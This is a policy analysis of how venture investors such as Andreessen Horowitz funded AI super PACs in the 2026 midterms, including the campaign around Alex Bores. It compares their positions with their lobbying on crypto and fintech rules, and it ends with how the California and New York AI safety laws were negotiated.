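Firm size better predicts which venture investors gave. Andreessen Horowitz is by far the largest firm in the earlier comparison, and by the free-rider argument, the investor with the most at stake should pay for nearly everything. But super PACs in many fields rely on a few very rich people, so the same pattern could appear if the donors cared only about ideology.

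The Brockmans gave a third of the money, and fund deadlines can't explain their share. They don't run a venture fund, so they have no limited partners to repay and no deadline to sell. The portfolio explanation was meant for venture investors, but it would be more convincing if people without a fund didn't spend in the same way.

### The Alex Bores primary

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He then sought the Democratic nomination for New York's 12th Congressional District.

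*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on one candidate, or 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. Stan puts Public First's spending closer to $15 million.

Some of the advertisements against Bores were about immigration, not AI. He had worked at Palantir and quit over its contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to the Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities* (2026). Leading the Future used his old job to attack him in a primary where many voters disliked ICE, even though it named a Palantir co-founder among its donors. Its choice of subject suggests it didn't expect Democratic voters to reject a candidate because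 he supported regulating AI.

Although defeating Bores could not repeal a law New York had already passed, it could keep him out of Congress, where he might have fought preemption, or warn other politicians against writing similar bills. The second motive seems important because he was practically the only candidate the network attacked. The $8.2 million it spent against him equals its total spending against candidates in the midterms.

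He seems an odd target if investors fear approval rules much more than disclosure rules, since the final version of his law mostly requires disclosure. An affiliate of Leading the Future supported a similar bill in Illinois. The network may have been reacting to his stricter original bill, or it may have mainly wanted to make an example of him.

Bores lost in June 2026, finishing second to Micah Lasher. His loss doesn't prove the attacks worked, because Public First had outspent Leading the Future by about 60%, and he might have lost even if neither network had spent anything. A supporter of regulation still won, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

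According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told The Intercept that he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. Another politician could conclude from his defeat that writing an AI safety bill might attract $8 million in attacks, or that it might attract $13 million in support.

### The November results

The networks spent much more cautiously after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election.

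The people Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. But a network that wants access to lawmakers also has a good reason to support likely winners. A safe incumbent may welcome a modest amount of help, whereas a group could spend tens of millions of dollars on a close Senate race and still see its candidate lose.

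The Intercept published its figure five days before the election, and later spending may have raised the share somewhat. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

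The network spent $37.6 million on candidates, about half of what it had raised. It had a little over $20 million left after the election, and the rest had gone to other costs, including a state committee in Florida.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own results were hardly better. It had spent more than half its money on Bores, and most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune count. The AI money therefore probably mattered less to those Republicans' results than their party did.

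Leading the Future had a different goal. In July a spokesperson said its money would help in "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By that standard, every friendly candidate who wins a safe seat counts as a success. White (2026) disagrees in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She writes that the crypto and AI groups won the races their candidates were always going to win, while most of the money they spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

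Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. These votes are clearer evidence of public opinion than the defeat of any one candidate, but they concern land, electricity and noise as well as AI. A voter who doesn't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion on whether developers should test models for catastrophic risks.

### Why a win rate does not measure influence

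A network can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would probably win anyway. One that backs 40 candidates with a 98% chance of winning and 10 with an even chance should expect to win about 44 of the 50 races, or 88%, even if its advertisements have no effect. Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, advertised a similar rate after 2026, although White found that it had won only 10 of its 18 competitive races.

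Suppose another network spends all its money on 10 candidates who each have a 30% chance of winning, and raises each candidate's chance to 40%. On average, only four of them would win, but that is one more than would have won without the spending.

Leading the Future's early victories included two Texas candidates who won their primaries outright, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Texas requires a run-off when nobody gets a majority. American Mission had spent $747,550 on one of the candidates and $511,025 on the other.

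A win is also weak evidence about AI policy if the candidate's position is unclear. Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for Senate in Oklahoma, so both could claim success if he won. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin.

A network can have a great deal of influence without winning any races. If a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of being attacked in the next primary, the network has achieved its aim without spending anything in that district. A better measure of influence than races won would compare how legislators voted on AI bills, and which ones they introduced, before and after the spending began. It would also have to separate the effect of the money from that of public opinion, which moved against the industry at the same time.

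### Financial interest or personal politics

The donations can't show whether Andreessen and Horowitz were protecting their portfolio or promoting their beliefs, because either motive would lead them to support the same candidates. They own a large amount of AI stock, and they publicly opposed this kind of regulation before most of the current bills existed.

The size of a gift doesn't show whether the donor expects to profit from it. For someone worth $2 billion, $25 million is 1.25% of their wealth, equivalent to $1,250 for a household worth $100,000. Such a donor could afford to spend that much on a cause without expecting any money back, but may also own so much AI stock that even a small change in its value would repay the gift.

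The network's choice of candidates is slightly more informative about its donors' motives. Apart from the campaign against Bores, Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Donors who cared only about their party wouldn't have paid for both. But an investor protecting a portfolio and someone who sincerely believes that AI regulation is harmful would both support friendly candidates in either party.

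Conway's other donations show more party loyalty. Follow the Crypto's *Ron Conway* lists about $2 million to a super PAC that supports House Democrats and $578,200 to the party's House campaign committee, together about five times what he gave Think Big. By October 2026 he regretted supporting Leading the Future, according to Jay Carney, who works for him. Nothing indicates that his holdings had changed, so his party politics are a more likely reason for the regret.

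Partners who share a portfolio often follow their own politics when they donate their own money, and they can disagree about which party to fund. Brice (2024) found "dueling interests" in political giving at Sequoia and Khosla Ventures. Those donations don't show that the partners disagreed about AI rules, because the parties and candidates who received them had positions on many subjects.

Brockman's decision to stop giving comes closest to testing the two motives, because he changed his mind while he still owned his OpenAI shares. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 he told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the issue "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from OpenAI's employees.

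Protecting his shares from regulation should have given Brockman about as much reason to donate as before, so his reversal may have had a different financial motive. OpenAI depends on its researchers, and it also risked losing customers. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that a campaign called QuitGPT said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT over his donations, which included $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. Many probably weren't paying customers, but the threat still gave him a business reason to stop.

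Donations can also reflect a company's interests rather than the donor's own politics. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, recently gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC, although none of his few earlier donations had gone to Republican candidates. Shultz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that the change coincided with Anthropic's efforts to improve relations with the Trump administration. Brown may have changed his views, but a researcher who used his recent donations to measure his politics might instead be measuring what was useful to Anthropic.

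## How the same investors acted on crypto and fintech

Venture investors fought over the rules for crypto and fintech before the first AI safety bills. Crypto companies create digital assets or run the exchanges where people trade them. Fintech companies offer financial services such as payments and short-term credit, usually in competition with banks. Many of the investors are the same as in AI, including Andreessen Horowitz, and their funds also depend on a few very large successes, but the rules and the ways investors cash out differ.

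Comparing the investors' actions on crypto and fintech makes it possible to separate two explanations that the AI donations could not. An investor who dislikes regulation on principle should oppose most new rules in every industry, while one protecting a portfolio should support any rule that helps its companies, even if it imposes heavy duties on somebody else.

### How tokens let investors sell early

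A crypto startup can issue tokens, digital units that people trade on exchanges and can often use to access the startup's network. Its venture investors commonly buy shares together with a right to some of the tokens. They usually agree not to sell for about a year after the tokens launch, and then receive them in instalments over the next few years. A fund can therefore start selling tokens for cash two or three years after it invests, while the company is still private.

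To an investor who requires a return of 25% a year, $1 billion is worth $512 million today if it arrives in three years and $168 million if it arrives in eight, which is roughly the median wait for a stock market listing.

Investors can also sell tokens early and avoid losses if the project later fails, though some keep them. When the Luna token collapsed in May 2022, the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital had reportedly already sold most of its holding, turning $1.7 million into about $170 million. Hashed, a South Korean venture firm, reportedly still held tokens that had been worth more than $3 billion at their peak.

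Crypto investors have fought regulation at least as hard as AI investors, even though few of their funds would run out of time. Crypto therefore gives little support to the idea that investors lobby because a fund is about to end. It fits better with the idea that they defend whatever lets them sell, since the rules they fought over determined whether they could exit early at all. In the example above, a fund that lost the right to sell tokens and had to wait for a listing would lose two-thirds of the present value of its gain, compared with a fifth for a one-year delay.

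### What the crypto industry wanted from Congress

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, argued for years that many crypto tokens were securities. Companies generally must register securities before selling them to the public, and exchanges that list them must register too. Public Citizen (2024) found that four of the eight companies then funding crypto super PACs had settled or were facing SEC charges. The SEC sought nearly $2 billion in penalties from the payments company Ripple Labs alone, although a judge later set the figure at $125 million.

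The industry's main request was a federal law that would make its products clearly legal. The Clarity Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary in the legislative database Amendment, a network could move from SEC to CFTC oversight by being certified as a "mature blockchain system". The bill would also require exchanges to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own, while exempting some services that run without a central operator.

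A certification requirement for crypto resembles the licensing that AI investors should fear most, but crypto and AI companies differ in what they could do without such rules. Suppose a crypto startup is worth $1 billion if its token can trade freely and $100 million if it can't, and unclear law gives it a 40% chance of trading freely. Its expected value is $460 million. If certification raised that chance to 70% but took a year, the expected value would be $730 million, or $584 million after discounting the delay at 25%. The investor should welcome the requirement. An AI developer can already release its models without permission, so a licence could only lower its chance of reaching the market, unless the licence attracted customers who would otherwise stay away.

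Congress has given the industry part of what it wanted. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 created a legal framework for stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The Clarity Act, however, has stalled in the Senate. On September 13, 2026, Republican leaders released a 635-page revision, calling it their final offer to Democrats. *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text* (Ng, 2026) reports that the largest changes concerned government officials' own dealings in digital assets, a sensitive subject because President Trump's family has crypto businesses. Two days later, the Senate failed to advance the bill (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026).

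The current text of the CLARITY Act lapses on January 3, 2027, when a new Congress begins. In mid-November, Senator Cynthia Lummis was still trying to rescue it by arguing that it closed a loophole Democrats had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). Analysts at DefiLlama Research and the exchange Bybit thought passage before the deadline was possible but unlikely (Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*). The head of one crypto company expects no movement until 2028 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*).

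Federal agencies have given the crypto industry much of the relief it sought. White reports in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that they have dropped or paused at least 21 investigations and enforcement actions against crypto companies since Trump took office. A later administration could undo this relief, so a fund that expects to sell its tokens before 2029 needs a permanent law less than an exchange that plans to stay in business for decades.

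### Who paid for Fairshake

Fairshake is the crypto industry's main network of super PACs. Its lead committee funds one affiliate for Republicans (Defend American Jobs) and another for Democrats (Protect Progress), a structure that Leading the Future later copied. The Cedar Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit that shares a spokesman with Fairshake, runs issue advertisements without naming its donors. The foundation denies any formal connection to the network.

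Andreessen Horowitz announced a $25 million gift in May 2024 that brought its total to $47 million, according to Fortune (2024). Follow the Crypto's *FairShake* lists $44 million of this as going to the lead committee, all in the names of the firm's two founders. The exchange Coinbase and its employees gave the committee $46.5 million, and Ripple gave $45 million.

At the usual 20% carry, the firm's crypto funds would have to gain an extra $235 million for its partners to earn back $47 million. The crypto arm managed $7.6 billion at the time, so a gain of about 3% would have been enough. Crypto prices often move by more than that in a day, and the law in question could determine whether some tokens could be sold in the United States at all. A financial motive is therefore easy to believe, although the partners may also have acted out of conviction.

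Other venture investors gave far less. Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures gave $1.05 million, two partners at Paradigm gave $500,000 between them, two at Multicoin Capital gave $200,000, and two at Blockchain Capital gave $100,000. Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave well over 90% of the money that came from recognisable venture investors. Paradigm is the most useful comparison because it is a large firm that invests almost entirely in crypto, yet its partners gave about one dollar for every $88 from the Andreessen Horowitz founders. This suggests that having most of a firm's money in an industry doesn't make its partners fund that industry's politics. Mancur Olson's argument that the largest stakeholder pays while others free-ride fits these donations better, and so does the simpler explanation that Andreessen and Horowitz like political campaigns.

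Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz had pledged another $23 million to Fairshake before the result of the 2024 election was known. The money arrived thirteen months later. For the 2026 election cycle, Citation Needed's *FairShake* lists $24 million from the firm's two founders, $64.3 million from Coinbase and $48.5 million from Ripple. The founders' crypto giving had fallen by about half from the previous cycle, while giving by the two companies had risen.

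Investors who can sell tokens early may lose interest sooner than operating companies, and these figures are consistent with that. But the founders also gave $50 million to the AI network in the same period, so they may have moved their money to the industry where their firm was investing more. Duong (2026), writing for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, reported that the firm and its founders had given $115.5 million to federal politics this cycle, including $74 million to the main crypto and AI committees. More than a third of their giving went elsewhere, including to Trump's own super PAC.

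Portfolio companies can also cover much of their investors' political costs. Duong lists Coinbase, Ripple and the trading platform Uniswap as Andreessen Horowitz investments, and found that they had given Fairshake more than $81 million since January 2025. The firm bears part of that cost through any shares it still owns in them.

Donors with similar interests have split over party politics. The Winklevoss twins, who run the exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake about $5 million in 2024 but had given it nothing in the 2026 cycle by early 2026. *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) reports that they instead gave more than $21 million to a new committee that openly backs Trump. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) recounts that Ron Conway, an investor who later gave to Leading the Future, had donated $500,000 to Fairshake but broke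 with the group when it paid for advertisements against a Democratic senator. None of these donors is known to have changed his mind about crypto rules. Their holdings may explain why they wanted friendly legislation, but party loyalty seems to explain which groups they funded.

### What the crypto money won

Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in 2024 and claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of them. It spent $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and after he lost, it announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts".

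That claim was plausible but hard to prove. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 percentage points in 2024, while Brown lost by less than four, so Brown might well have lost without any crypto money. The advertisements were about jobs and immigration, so the result is poor evidence of what voters thought about crypto. Fairshake also spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, according to Fortune, and she lost to Adam Schiff.

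Brown ran again in 2026 and won a special election for Ohio's other Senate seat, although crypto groups spent $64 million opposing him, 60% more than Fairshake had in 2024.

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they were expected to be and found that the network won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had supported the losing side. It did better in primaries than in November, when it lost three of its four competitive general election races. It won the fourth, in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against an independent challenger to a Republican senator.

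The 91% rate from 2024 may have a similar explanation, since White describes the same practice of spreading modest sums across safe seats. But the network also had a famous victory in 2024, the defeat of Sherrod Brown, and lawmakers' fear of a similar defeat probably gave it more influence than the safe seats did.

That fear was not enough to pass the Clarity Act, which the Senate blocked in September 2026, seven weeks before Brown's return, when Fairshake's reputation was still largely intact. The industry has won more from agencies led by Trump appointees than from the Congress it spent so much to elect. Andreessen Horowitz's AI lobbying has followed a similar course. A moratorium on state laws failed in Congress, but an executive order against them succeeded.

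### When investors wanted a mandate

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis, gives people a right to their own financial records. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to enforce it. Under this system, known as open banking, banks would have to pass a customer's data free of charge to any authorised company the customer chose, such as a budgeting app or a rival lender.

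Banks immediately sued over the rule. When the CFPB's new leadership also asked the court to strike it down in 2025, the Financial Technology Association, which represents fintech companies, intervened to defend it.

The dispute became urgent that summer because JPMorgan Chase planned to charge for access. Press reports put the proposed bill for Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, at about $300 million a year, or roughly three-quarters of its revenue. Andreessen Horowitz invested in Plaid in 2018. In August 2025 Alex Rampell, a general partner at the firm, accused large banks of trying to strangle fintech and crypto apps with high fees, and urged the Trump administration to stop them. Less than a year earlier, Marc Andreessen had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the CFPB existed to terrorise financial companies and block new competitors.

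Rampell's support for making banks provide a service for free is inconsistent with opposing regulation in general. It makes sense if the firm judges a rule by its effect on startups, but it also fits a sincere belief in competition, since customers who can't move their data can't easily leave a bank. Rampell is one partner at one firm, and most of the public defence came from the companies, so it is hard to tell how many other venture investors cared.

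The rule also created risks for the public. *Your bank data are being stolen* (Marchand, 2026) argues that forcing banks to share records with outside companies increases the risk of identity theft. A fund that owns a data company gains from more sharing but bears little of the loss when criminals steal a customer's records, so its support for the rule doesn't suggest that it would generally accept rules that protect the public.

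Investors now face a dispute over data-access fees. By August 2026 the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expected fintechs to sue if the fees were high and banks to sue if they were low. JPMorgan and Plaid had already agreed on a price in September 2025. A large company such as Plaid may be able to afford fees that would shut out a new competitor, so investors in the two could eventually want different rules.

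### When the same kind of company resisted

Wage-advance apps let workers draw part of their pay before payday. EarnIn, whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz, asks users for optional tips and charges for faster transfers. In July 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating such advances as loans and counting many of these tips and fees as finance charges. Companies would have had to state the cost as an annual interest rate.

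The annual rate would have looked alarming, since a worker who borrows $100 for ten days and pays $4 in tips and fees is paying the equivalent of 146% a year. Companies objected that an annual rate misrepresents a small payment for getting wages a person has already earned a few days early. Consumer groups answered that many people take advances repeatedly, so the yearly cost matters.

The companies fought the proposal, and the CFPB dropped it after the change of administration. In December 2025 the agency declared that certain advances repaid through payroll deductions were not credit under federal lending law.

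This rule mainly required disclosure, which investors should mind much less than an approval requirement. They may have opposed it because the disclosure could drive away customers. An ordinary user who sees a figure of 146% could close the app, whereas an AI developer probably loses few customers by publishing a safety plan. How strict a rule is legally can therefore be a poor guide to how much it threatens the business.

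The industry supported some rules. Wage-advance companies backed state laws, beginning with Nevada's in 2023, that required them to get a licence but kept their products outside lending laws. They accepted licensing in return for a secure legal position, much as crypto companies were prepared to accept registration. The investors' role in both cases is hard to trace because the companies and their trade groups did most of the public lobbying.

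### Zenefits and the cost of growing first

Zenefits gave small businesses free software for managing staff and made its money by brokering their health insurance. Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round in 2014 and took a seat on the board. Within a year, investors valued the company at $4.5 billion.

In late 2014, Utah's insurance regulator ruled that Zenefits' free software was an illegal inducement to buy insurance. Zenefits campaigned publicly against the ruling, and in 2015 the state's lawmakers changed the law to allow the product. This was what *Risk-Seeking Governance* calls regulatory entrepreneurship, the strategy that worked for Uber and Airbnb.

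The company ran no such campaign against insurance licensing laws, but it let unlicensed staff sell policies in several states. Its founder and chief executive, Parker Conrad, had also created a program that made it look as though employees were taking an online training course that California required. According to press accounts, the company's lead investor pressed it to raise its sales targets. The company could hire hundreds of salespeople faster by letting them start before they were qualified.

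Nobody has shown that the investors knew about the unlicensed sales or the program. Pressure to grow is so common in venture-backed companies that it can't explain why this one broke the law when most others did not. The case does show how a target set by an investor can work against a rule without anyone lobbying. Unlike a bill, a conversation about next year's revenue left no public record.

The board changed its approach after journalists exposed the practice. Conrad resigned in February 2016 and was replaced by David Sacks, the investor who later advised the White House on AI and crypto. Sacks told staff that the company's controls had been inadequate and made compliance a priority. California fined Zenefits $7 million but suspended half of the fine. Investors who had bought shares at the $4.5 billion valuation gave up possible legal claims in exchange for extra shares, as if they had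 bought at a $2 billion valuation, which diluted the stakes of other shareholders.

By 2016 Zenefits was an outlier worth protecting. Investors might support stronger internal controls at a large AI developer for the same reason, but they would still have no obvious reason to want a law imposing those controls on all their other companies.

### What the cases have in common

The table sets out the main rules by their effect on the companies and the position those companies took.

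| Rule | Effect on venture-backed companies | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Act | Gives tokens a legal route to market | Support |
| Open banking rule | Gives apps free access to bank customers' data | Support |
| Utah's 2015 insurance law | Makes Zenefits' free software legal | Support |
| State licences for wage advances | Adds duties but keeps advances outside lending law | Support |
| Federal proposal to treat wage advances as loans | Forces apps to advertise very high interest rates | Opposition |
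| Licences for insurance sales staff | Slows hiring | Evasion at Zenefits |

The companies backed rules that opened a market to them and resisted rules that slowed them down. The known views of their investors, such as Rampell's on open banking and Andreessen Horowitz's on crypto, match the companies' positions. This is good evidence that venture investors do not simply oppose regulation. It is weaker evidence that money determines their views, because someone who believes that startups benefit society and that established companies use the law to suppress startups would have taken the same side every time.

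The political spending of Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, does not fit well with a general belief in light regulation. According to Duong, Larsen was the only funder of a super PAC that supported Alex Bores, the New York politician who wrote an AI safety law. Ripple, meanwhile, was one of the largest donors to Fairshake. Larsen may have wanted permissive rules for crypto but not for AI because he thought AI was more dangerous, or because he had less to lose from regulating it.

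The crypto and AI campaigns also overlap. Josh Vlasto has been a spokesman for Fairshake and a leader of Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, who helped set up Fairshake, sits on Coinbase's board and is an executive at OpenAI. By mid-2026 White had found 15 races in which crypto and AI committees were both active. In seven of them, the two networks' Republican arms had supported the same candidate. Andreessen Horowitz could therefore have repeated a strategy because its staff knew how to run it, which makes its behaviour in the two industries closer to one observation than two.

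### Where AI is different

In crypto and fintech, the people at greatest risk are mostly customers. The failures of 2022, including Luna and the exchange FTX, destroyed billions of dollars that people had chosen to put into crypto. Customers who lost money, or know someone who did, may stay away, so investors can gain from a rule that makes a market feel safe, such as the Clarity Act's requirement to separate customers' assets. But an AI model that helped someone carry out a cyberattack could harm people who had never used it, and preventing that harm would do less to attract customers. Investors' support for consumer protection in crypto is therefore a poor guide to their views on catastrophic AI risks.

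This contrast has exceptions. White warns that crypto's growing links with banks and retirement accounts could spread the losses from a future crash to taxpayers. Some AI rules, such as those on companion chatbots, protect users much as financial rules do.

Public attention probably makes AI a harder issue for donors than crypto. In a survey by the news outlet CoinDesk, 55% of voters did not know that Trump was personally involved in the crypto industry. When few people think about an industry, it can spend heavily on a candidate without becoming an election issue itself. Many towns have faced unpopular proposals for AI data centres, so politicians can win votes by attacking AI, and an investor's support may hurt a candidate. Crypto donors have also met some resistance. Juliana Stratton won the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Illinois after criticising the roughly $10 million that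 Fairshake had spent against her.

The largest difference is the size of the portfolio companies. In open banking, venture investors owned the challengers, and the government was forcing established banks to open up to competition. In AI, venture funds own part of the dominant companies. Campaign Legal Center put the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026, about what JPMorgan was worth at the end of 2025. A rule that opens the AI market to newcomers may hurt the companies that dominate it, so the fintech pattern no longer points to the same position for all investors.

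An AI version of the open banking rule would show this. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to let customers move their conversation histories and personal settings to any competing service for free. Investors in small startups would have the same reason to support the rule that Plaid's investors had in 2025. Investors whose main holding was OpenAI would be in JPMorgan's position, because OpenAI would want to keep its customers and guard its data. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI and in many young AI companies, and says it speaks for the small ones. Its position on such a rule would be more informative than its opposition to another safety bill, because its holdings and its stated principles might favor different positions.

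## What the findings mean for coalitions on either side

California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025, but only after lawmakers dropped provisions that technology companies and investors disliked. Some opponents then softened their opposition, while others kept objecting. Their reactions give coalitions some evidence of which concessions change an investor's position.

### The bargains in California and New York

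Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The new bill was much lighter from the start, and Wiener weakened it further when technology lobbyists complained about early drafts, according to the San Francisco Public Press. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill and ended up close to California's law.

| | SB 53, earlier text | SB 53, final | RAISE Act, earlier text | RAISE Act, final |
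|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main size threshold | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None | Yearly | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

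In California, the bill's critics disagreed about the size threshold. A California State Assembly committee's analysis shows that the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups welcomed some of the amendments but objected to exempting smaller developers. They argued that a small company such as China's DeepSeek could also build a dangerous model. Andreessen Horowitz liked the exemption. Its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, praised "thoughtful provisions that account for the distinct needs of startups" but objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

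Y Combinator and NVCA both fought SB 1047 but don't appear among the registered opponents of SB 53. They may have cared less about the lighter bill. But Andreessen Horowitz lobbied on SB 53 and isn't on the list either, so a missing name doesn't prove that an organization stayed out.

Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto of New York's RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition that Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI bills in the state that year, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Alex Bores, the bill's author, said he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and received detailed comments from some, while venture groups in California declined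 to negotiate over the text.

Local investors objected too. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) printed a letter with 30 named signatories, ten of them from Union Square Ventures. The signatories warned that there were too few qualified auditors, so compulsory audits would delay development, and that liability would deter people from releasing open-source models. Some had no obvious stake in a frontier developer, including three from MetaProp, which specialises in property technology. The final law doesn't require audits and has much lower penalties, but the letter doesn't show whether those changes would have satisfied the signatories.

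Governor Kathy Hochul made the largest changes after the legislature passed the bill. She replaced the whole text with language close to California's SB 53, according to David Dayen of The American Prospect. The investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC, a local industry association, had recently held fundraisers for her, as had the bill's supporters. Tech:NYC had asked for a law more like California's, but her draft went further than the group wanted, according to unnamed sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

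Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that lawmakers won back the 72-hour deadline and a new state office to oversee AI. They lost the ban on risky releases and the threshold based on computing costs. Losing the threshold matters to venture investors because a young developer can raise billions of dollars before it has much revenue. Transformer's example is Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be training large models without selling anything.

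Tech:NYC had asked for particular changes and accepted the law once it got most of them, calling the result "a positive step" (Tech:NYC, 2025). The firms that wanted a veto didn't get one, though their campaign may have made Hochul's rewrite look like a compromise.

### The fight over preemption

Opponents of state rules also tried to override them at the federal level. The Senate dropped a moratorium on state AI laws in mid-2025, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that winter. President Trump's executive order followed in December, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but the order didn't cancel any state law. The New York and California laws both remained in force when Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

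In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year suspension of state laws on AI model development. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because it would preempt state laws (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

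Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office collected praise for it in a release, *What They're Saying*, which quotes safety advocates and the Alliance for a Better Future but no venture firm. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the Alliance, a conservative group, as an ally of the super PAC Leading the Future.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by December. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Trahan's revised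 FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The June draft would have given investors temporary preemption in return for accepting federal audits. Six months later, they faced a possible licensing law with no preemption. Those who held out for a better offer may have misjudged how quickly opinion would change after a summer of AI incidents. But none of the bills has passed, so they haven't yet lost anything by holding out.

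### Exempting small companies

Supporters of AI safety rules who exempt small companies assume that investors oppose rules because of the companies they own stakes in. The best evidence for this is that SB 53 drew a quieter reaction than SB 1047, but SB 53 was also a much weaker bill, which could explain the difference.

The exemption for startups does little to protect a firm that also owns part of a frontier developer. Andreessen Horowitz bought shares in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026), but the size of its stake isn't public. Suppose a firm has a $2 billion stake in a frontier developer and owns 100 startups that would each spend $500,000 on compliance. The exemption would save the startups $50 million in total, but it wouldn't stop the firm from losing as much if the rule lowered the value of its stake in the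 developer by 2.5%. The firm may also hope that one of the startups will grow too large for the exemption.

A revenue threshold can miss companies that a bill's supporters want to cover, such as Safe Superintelligence. A test based on computing costs could cover them, but their investors would then have a reason to fight the bill.

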